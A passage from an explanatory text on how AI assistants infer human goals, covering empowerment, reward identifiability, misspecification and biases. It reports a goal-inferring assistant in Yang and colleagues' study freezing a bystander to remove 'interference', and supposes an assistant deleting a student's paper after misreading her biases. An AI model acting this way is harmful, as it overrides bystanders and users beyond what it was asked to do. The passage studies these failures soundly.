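Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the final program, so the assistant should write that part and stop at the next real decision. They trained it on continuations from existing programs, each as long as possible while its total probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. In their study with people, the threshold was about 6%. Ten words that are each 95% predictable have a total probability of 60%, so the assistant would write them. If the next word had a probability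 of only 5%, the total would fall to 3%, below the threshold, and the assistant would leave that word to the programmer.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one that wrote up to 20 words or symbols at a time, without knowing which was which. Afterward, 78% said they would rather use the empowering one. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. These are the best results with real users for this approach, although they come from just two short programming problems.

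This assistant still has to predict what the programmer is about to write, but it doesn't guess when several continuations are plausible. That works well in programming, where much of the text is routine. In the Minecraft game, where most of the useful work required guessing the person's plan, the assistant that acted only when it was confident of their next move built 2.3% of the house.

People also don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and an assistant shouldn't try to prevent that. Many ordinary requests limit a person's options in smaller ways. Someone who books a table for eight o'clock, for example, gives up other plans for the evening.

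Increasing one person's control can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
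|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem isn't specific to empowerment. With powerful assistants, it was much worse under goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to remove it. The empowering assistant already modeled his movements as random, so it had less reason to stop him. When they trained an assistant to increase both people's empowerment equally, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where he had previously lost out, but the user earned significantly less reward.

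## When the assistant's model of the person is wrong

Every method of inferring rewards, from the maze with three goals to the Minecraft assistant, relies on a model of how people act on their wishes. If the model is wrong, watching for longer can make an assistant more confident in a wrong conclusion. Even with the right model and unlimited observations, an assistant may be unable to tell what a person wants, because different wishes can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

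### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell's zero reward is the extreme case. A man who cares about nothing might do anything, including put magazines in a cabinet. Assuming softmax choice rules out the zero reward, since a person with no preferences would then act at random, but many other reward functions remain possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. They construct a reward function that fits any softmax chooser perfectly by rewarding each action with the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it.

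The man in the corridor who wants the lift steps right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. The recipe gives him a reward of about −0.1 for stepping right and −2.1 for left. A man with those rewards would have no interest in the lift, but he would step right exactly as often because he prefers stepping right.

An assistant that believes the wrong explanation will send the man the wrong way if the lift moves to the other end of the corridor, though the mistake makes no difference while the lift stays where it is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for the three standard models of choice (perfect optimality, softmax choice and a close relative of softmax). Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if the assistant uses the function in the environment where it learned it,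 but the function is not guaranteed to work in a new environment.

Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that was trained to imitate an expert's movements and failed completely after researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method separates the expert's reward, meaning what the expert values, from the effects of the particular body and surroundings. A robot trained on that reward learned to crawl.

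Watching the same person in different surroundings also helps. If the lift were on the left one morning, an observer could tell whether the man wants the lift or likes stepping right. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to identify a reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them.

### A man who wants the opposite

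That proof assumes that the person is trying to get what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Here are four explanations of the man at the cabinet:

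| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| The magazines inside | Well |
| The magazines anywhere but inside | So badly that he always does the worst thing for his purpose |
| Nothing | He does the same things whatever he wants |
| To do each action for its own sake | One action at a time, ignoring what comes next |

All four predict every movement he will ever make, in any building, so watching him in new surroundings doesn't help tell them apart. An assistant that can't rule any of them out can't find a safe compromise. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

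Choosing the simplest explanation hardly helps to distinguish a man who wants the magazines inside and plans well from one who wants the opposite and plans against his own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program for the first man can be turned into one for the second by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, which adds very little to the program's length.

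The explanation that the man wants nothing is even simpler. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else. A realistic account of a person needs more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she buys wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are more complex but don't prove it, because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. Program length, the measure of simplicity here, also depends on the programming language.

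Yet people explain each other's behaviour all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. The infants who expected a shape to take an efficient path were making one of these assumptions, which rules out the man who always does the worst thing.

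That is a good enough answer for someone building an assistant, but it means that observing behaviour can never fully test the assumptions. Asking the man doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour. If he always does the worst thing for his purpose, he will also say that he wants the magazines inside. The assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say. People also differ in some of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

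### Which mistakes are harmless?

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between how an observer assumes people choose and how they actually choose. Every real assistant's assumptions are somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small mismatch leads to only a small error in inferring a person's goals.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches are harmless when the assistant has unlimited data. An assistant that expects people to choose perfectly can't tolerate any. One that expects softmax choice can tolerate quite a lot:

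- If it has the wrong rationality parameter $\beta$, it still ranks every policy correctly. It only gets the scale of the rewards wrong.
- If people's mistakes don't follow the softmax formula, it still identifies the best action in each situation, as long as people take that action more often than any other and take every action sometimes. For example, someone might choose the best of three options only 40% of the time, and the others 35% and 25%.

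The value of $\beta$ matters more when there is little data. After the man's first step in the corridor, for example, $\beta$ can change how sure an assistant is of his goal, and so whether the assistant asks him or acts.

Habits can violate the condition about the best action. Suppose a woman wants to take the stairs for exercise but presses the lift button six mornings in ten without thinking. A softmax assistant will infer that she prefers the lift, whatever its $\beta$ and however long it watches. People make this mistake too. The participants who predicted Bob's route to work seem to have underestimated the force of habit.

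An assistant can also be wrong about how much people care about the future. The *discount factor* is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. At 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99% of the same reward now. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, however small the error. In 2022, they had expected that it would give one.

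Suppose a reward function gives 990 units for entering a passage and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 now, which cancels the gain. The passage then doesn't affect behavior, so an assistant that assumes 0.99 can't tell whether the user's reward function includes this gain and loss. But if the user's real discount factor is 0.98, the loss is worth only 980, and each trip through the passage has a net value of 10 units. An assistant that included the gain and loss, and then planned with the correct discount factor, would send the user through the passage repeatedly. If both amounts were a thousand times as large, each trip would have a net value of 10,000 units.

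There is also no guarantee that the assistant will infer the user's preferences accurately if it is slightly wrong about what actions do or how often the user takes each one. The second error is less worrying than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how strong preferences are. It treats a user who chooses tea 51% of the time and one who chooses it 49% of the time as having opposite preferences. The assistant could easily mistake one for the other, but neither would mind much about getting the other drink.

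These results all concern the worst case. Nobody values walking through a passage in that way, and an assistant that considered only plausible reward functions would never propose it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions, but the restricted set must still include the true one.

Simple models can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Some of those travellers surely drove out of habit or didn't know a better road. But the system recommends routes on the same kind of road network it learned from, and an ambiguous reward function does least harm in that situation.

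### The coffee cupboard

An assistant that ignores a user's false beliefs is wrong about what he thinks his actions will do. But it can't infer both his beliefs and his rewards from his behaviour without further assumptions. If a person has two possible actions in each of ten situations, a complete record of his behaviour gives ten probabilities, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in his rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action does.

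Economists usually practise belief neglect on purpose by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Programs that learn rewards directly from records of what people did and what happened next rely on the same assumption, which often goes unstated.

Suppose a user wants either tea or coffee, and the two are equally likely. The tea and the coffee are in separate cupboards, and there is a 30% chance that somebody has swapped them without his knowledge. He goes to the cupboard where he expects to find what he wants, and opens the one that holds the coffee. There were four possibilities:

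| | Not swapped (70%) | Swapped (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| He wants coffee (50%) | Opens the coffee cupboard: 35% | Opens the tea cupboard: 15% |
| He wants tea (50%) | Opens the tea cupboard: 35% | Opens the coffee cupboard: 15% |

He opened the coffee cupboard, so only the 35% and 15% cases remain possible. The probability that he wants coffee is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. An assistant that ignores his beliefs assigns a probability of 1 to his wanting coffee and stops stocking tea.

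When someone opens the coffee cupboard, the assistant could do better by waiting a few seconds before inferring what he wants. If he wanted tea, he will probably close the door and try the other cupboard. The assistant could also start from what he wants and infer what he believes. If he says "I'm making tea" and then opens the coffee cupboard, he is mistaken about where the tea is. Similarly, in a study of professional tennis players cited by Rawat and Rust, the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game and used that to infer what each server believed about the chances of winning with different serves.

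### Can an assistant learn people's biases?

A person's false beliefs about the future also make their goals hard to infer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A softmax assistant can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

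Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the assistant assumes she overvalues whatever is immediate, it may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people walking around a grid with places to seek and places to avoid. Some were overconfident or too cautious, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were prone to temptation. A person who knows she would give in to a small reward nearby may take a long and risky detour to avoid it. An assistant that assumes softmax choice would infer that she dislikes the small reward.

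The researchers used a neural network as the planner and tried two methods:

- **Known rewards first.** They trained the network to reproduce the person's choices in tasks where they knew the rewards. They then fixed the network and adjusted the rewards in new tasks until it reproduced the choices there.
- **Nearly optimal planning.** Without any known rewards, they learned the planner and the rewards together, but favoured planners that were close to optimal. This ruled out the person who always does the worst thing.

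Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Learning how the person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The problem was very hard even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

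Laidlaw and colleagues made a similar compromise with their simulated Minecraft builder, which combined imitation with search. However, Rawat and Rust observed in August 2026 that there was still relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who can't plan perfectly.

### When mistakes reveal more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much an assistant could learn if it knew exactly which bias a person had. They simulated the people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. Each simulated person calculated the value of an action in the usual way, with one change. For example, some cared less about the future, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some gave too much weight to losses.

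In 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, an assistant with enough data could infer the reward function more accurately from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, depending on the strength of the bias. This was true of every bias tested except the one that distorts gains and losses.

In one driving example, a rational driver makes the same manoeuvre whether she prefers high or low speeds, because it is best in both cases. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she prefers high speeds and stays in lane if she prefers low speeds. An observer can therefore infer the preference only from the short-sighted driver's behaviour.

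Softmax mistakes are informative for a similar reason. Someone who never makes a mistake chooses tea every time, whether she likes it slightly more than coffee or much more. A softmax chooser with $\beta = 1$ picks tea 73% of the time if she values it one unit more than coffee and 95% of the time if she values it three units more, so an observer can estimate how strongly she prefers tea from how often she picks coffee.

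But the assistant has to account for the bias. When Chan and colleagues' program treated biased people as softmax choosers, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. They scored the program with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer.

The cupboard example shows how this can happen. An assistant that ignores the user's behaviour gives coffee a probability of 0.5 and has an average penalty of 0.69. One that allows for the swap gives coffee a probability of 0.7 and has an average penalty of 0.61. One that neglects the user's beliefs but leaves a little room for error gives coffee a probability of 0.99. Its average penalty is 1.39, because the penalty is very large in the 30% of cases where the user wanted tea.

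The assistant's model of a person's bias doesn't have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found evidence that a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength could still infer goals better than one that assumed softmax choice. But each simulated person in their study had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

### People who are still learning what they like

Some users don't know their own preferences yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that she likes thrillers best. An assistant that treats her early choices as informed will think she likes everything.

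What the assistant can learn depends on how she learns. First, suppose only that her average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best kind of film, shrinks towards zero. The assistant can then do well by predicting that her favourite is whatever she chose last. Its total shortfall is at most one unit more than her own. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the rest of her reward function. Once she watches only thrillers, her behaviour is the same whether she finds comedies almost as good or can't stand them, so the assistant won't know what to offer if the thrillers run out.

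Now suppose she is a softmax chooser whose estimates of her own tastes gradually become accurate. She keeps watching some of everything, so the assistant can infer how much she likes each kind from how often she chooses it. Her early experiments matter less as she watches more films. For example, she might watch ten thrillers, ten comedies and ten documentaries, and then choose thrillers 90% of the time. After ten more films, thrillers make up 48% of all she has watched. After 300 more, they make up 85%.

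These results are about an observer who only watches what a person does. A film service also chooses what to show a viewer. If it stops suggesting documentaries after she dislikes the first one, she may never find out that she would have liked the others.

They also assume that her tastes stay the same while she learns about them. A user whose tastes change can leave a similar record, with comedies at first and thrillers later, but an average over her whole history will be out of date. The language models in *HorizonBench* made this kind of mistake when they kept choosing the user's old preference. If she was only experimenting, her early choices are weak evidence of whether she likes comedies, but if her tastes changed, she did like them and may again.

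### One mistake, many users

If a colleague doesn't consider what the user believes and makes him coffee when he wanted tea, the mistake affects only one cup, and the user's reaction will probably correct it. An assistant that manages the shopping acts on the same inference every week, so it can keep repeating the mistake.

Suppose keeping the second drink in stock loses 0.1 units of value a day, and a user who can't have the drink he wants loses one unit. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to his wanting coffee, getting rid of the tea saves 0.1 units but loses 0.3 on average, so the assistant should keep it. If it assigns a probability of 1, getting rid of the tea appears to save 0.1 units and lose nothing. If a million users with a 30% chance of swapped cupboards open the one with the coffee, about 300,000 of them wanted tea. Copies of one assistant all make the same mistake,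 whereas a million human helpers would make different ones.

The assistant also changes the evidence it will see. If the tea is still there the next morning, the user's choice will show which drink he wants, because he now knows where everything is and will open the coffee cupboard only if he wants coffee. But if the assistant has got rid of the tea, people who wanted tea may drink coffee because there is nothing else. The records will then show a million coffee drinkers and appear to confirm the mistake, and more data of this kind will make the assistant more confident in it.

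### Do people have a reward function at all?

So far, the assistant's problem has been to find the right reward function. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed reward function can reliably represent human values, and that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games also have this problem. His argument has three parts.

The first comes from David Hume, who observed that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. If a user chooses one answer over another, her choice may reflect a deep commitment, a passing whim, or a misunderstanding of the options. Observing more of her choices won't settle which it was. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar argument and also cite Hume.

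Spizzirri draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality cannot be measured on a common scale. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two, but if Berlin is right, some pairs have no correct ranking.

Finally, an assistant changes the circumstances that give people's values their meaning. Suppose developers define consent as explicit approval and train the assistant to get it before doing anything important. After months of friendly conversation, the user may approve things she would once have refused. Her approval still meets the developers' definition of consent, but it may no longer protect her freedom to decide.

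Defenders of reward inference have answers to each part. They can make an assumption about how values lead to choices and use data only to fill in the details, as assistance games do, but Spizzirri replies that the assumption is itself a judgement about values. They can keep several separate scores instead of one, but he points out that the assistant still has to choose an action, so it needs some way of weighing them. They can also let the assistant go on learning. Spizzirri partly agrees with this answer, because his main complaint is about systems that stop revising their picture of what people value.

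In an assistance game, the assistant keeps learning about $\theta$, which represents what the person cares about, so part of this complaint doesn't apply. But the designers decide in advance what $\theta$ can express, and the assistant can't learn a value they left out. For many tasks, such as booking a table, this hardly matters, because a reward function only has to be accurate enough for the job. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a limited tool that people supervise.

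The disagreement matters more for larger decisions. Suppose a user can't choose between a job near her parents and a more interesting job abroad. If she valued them exactly equally, an extra £100 a year for one should settle it. If she still can't choose, Berlin's followers would say that the jobs have no common measure. A defender of reward functions could say that she values them almost equally and chooses with some randomness, so £100 changes the probabilities only slightly. Her behaviour fits both accounts. If the jobs are nearly tied, the assistant could choose for her and she would lose little, but if the choice is a conflict between values that only she can settle, the assistant should leave it to her.
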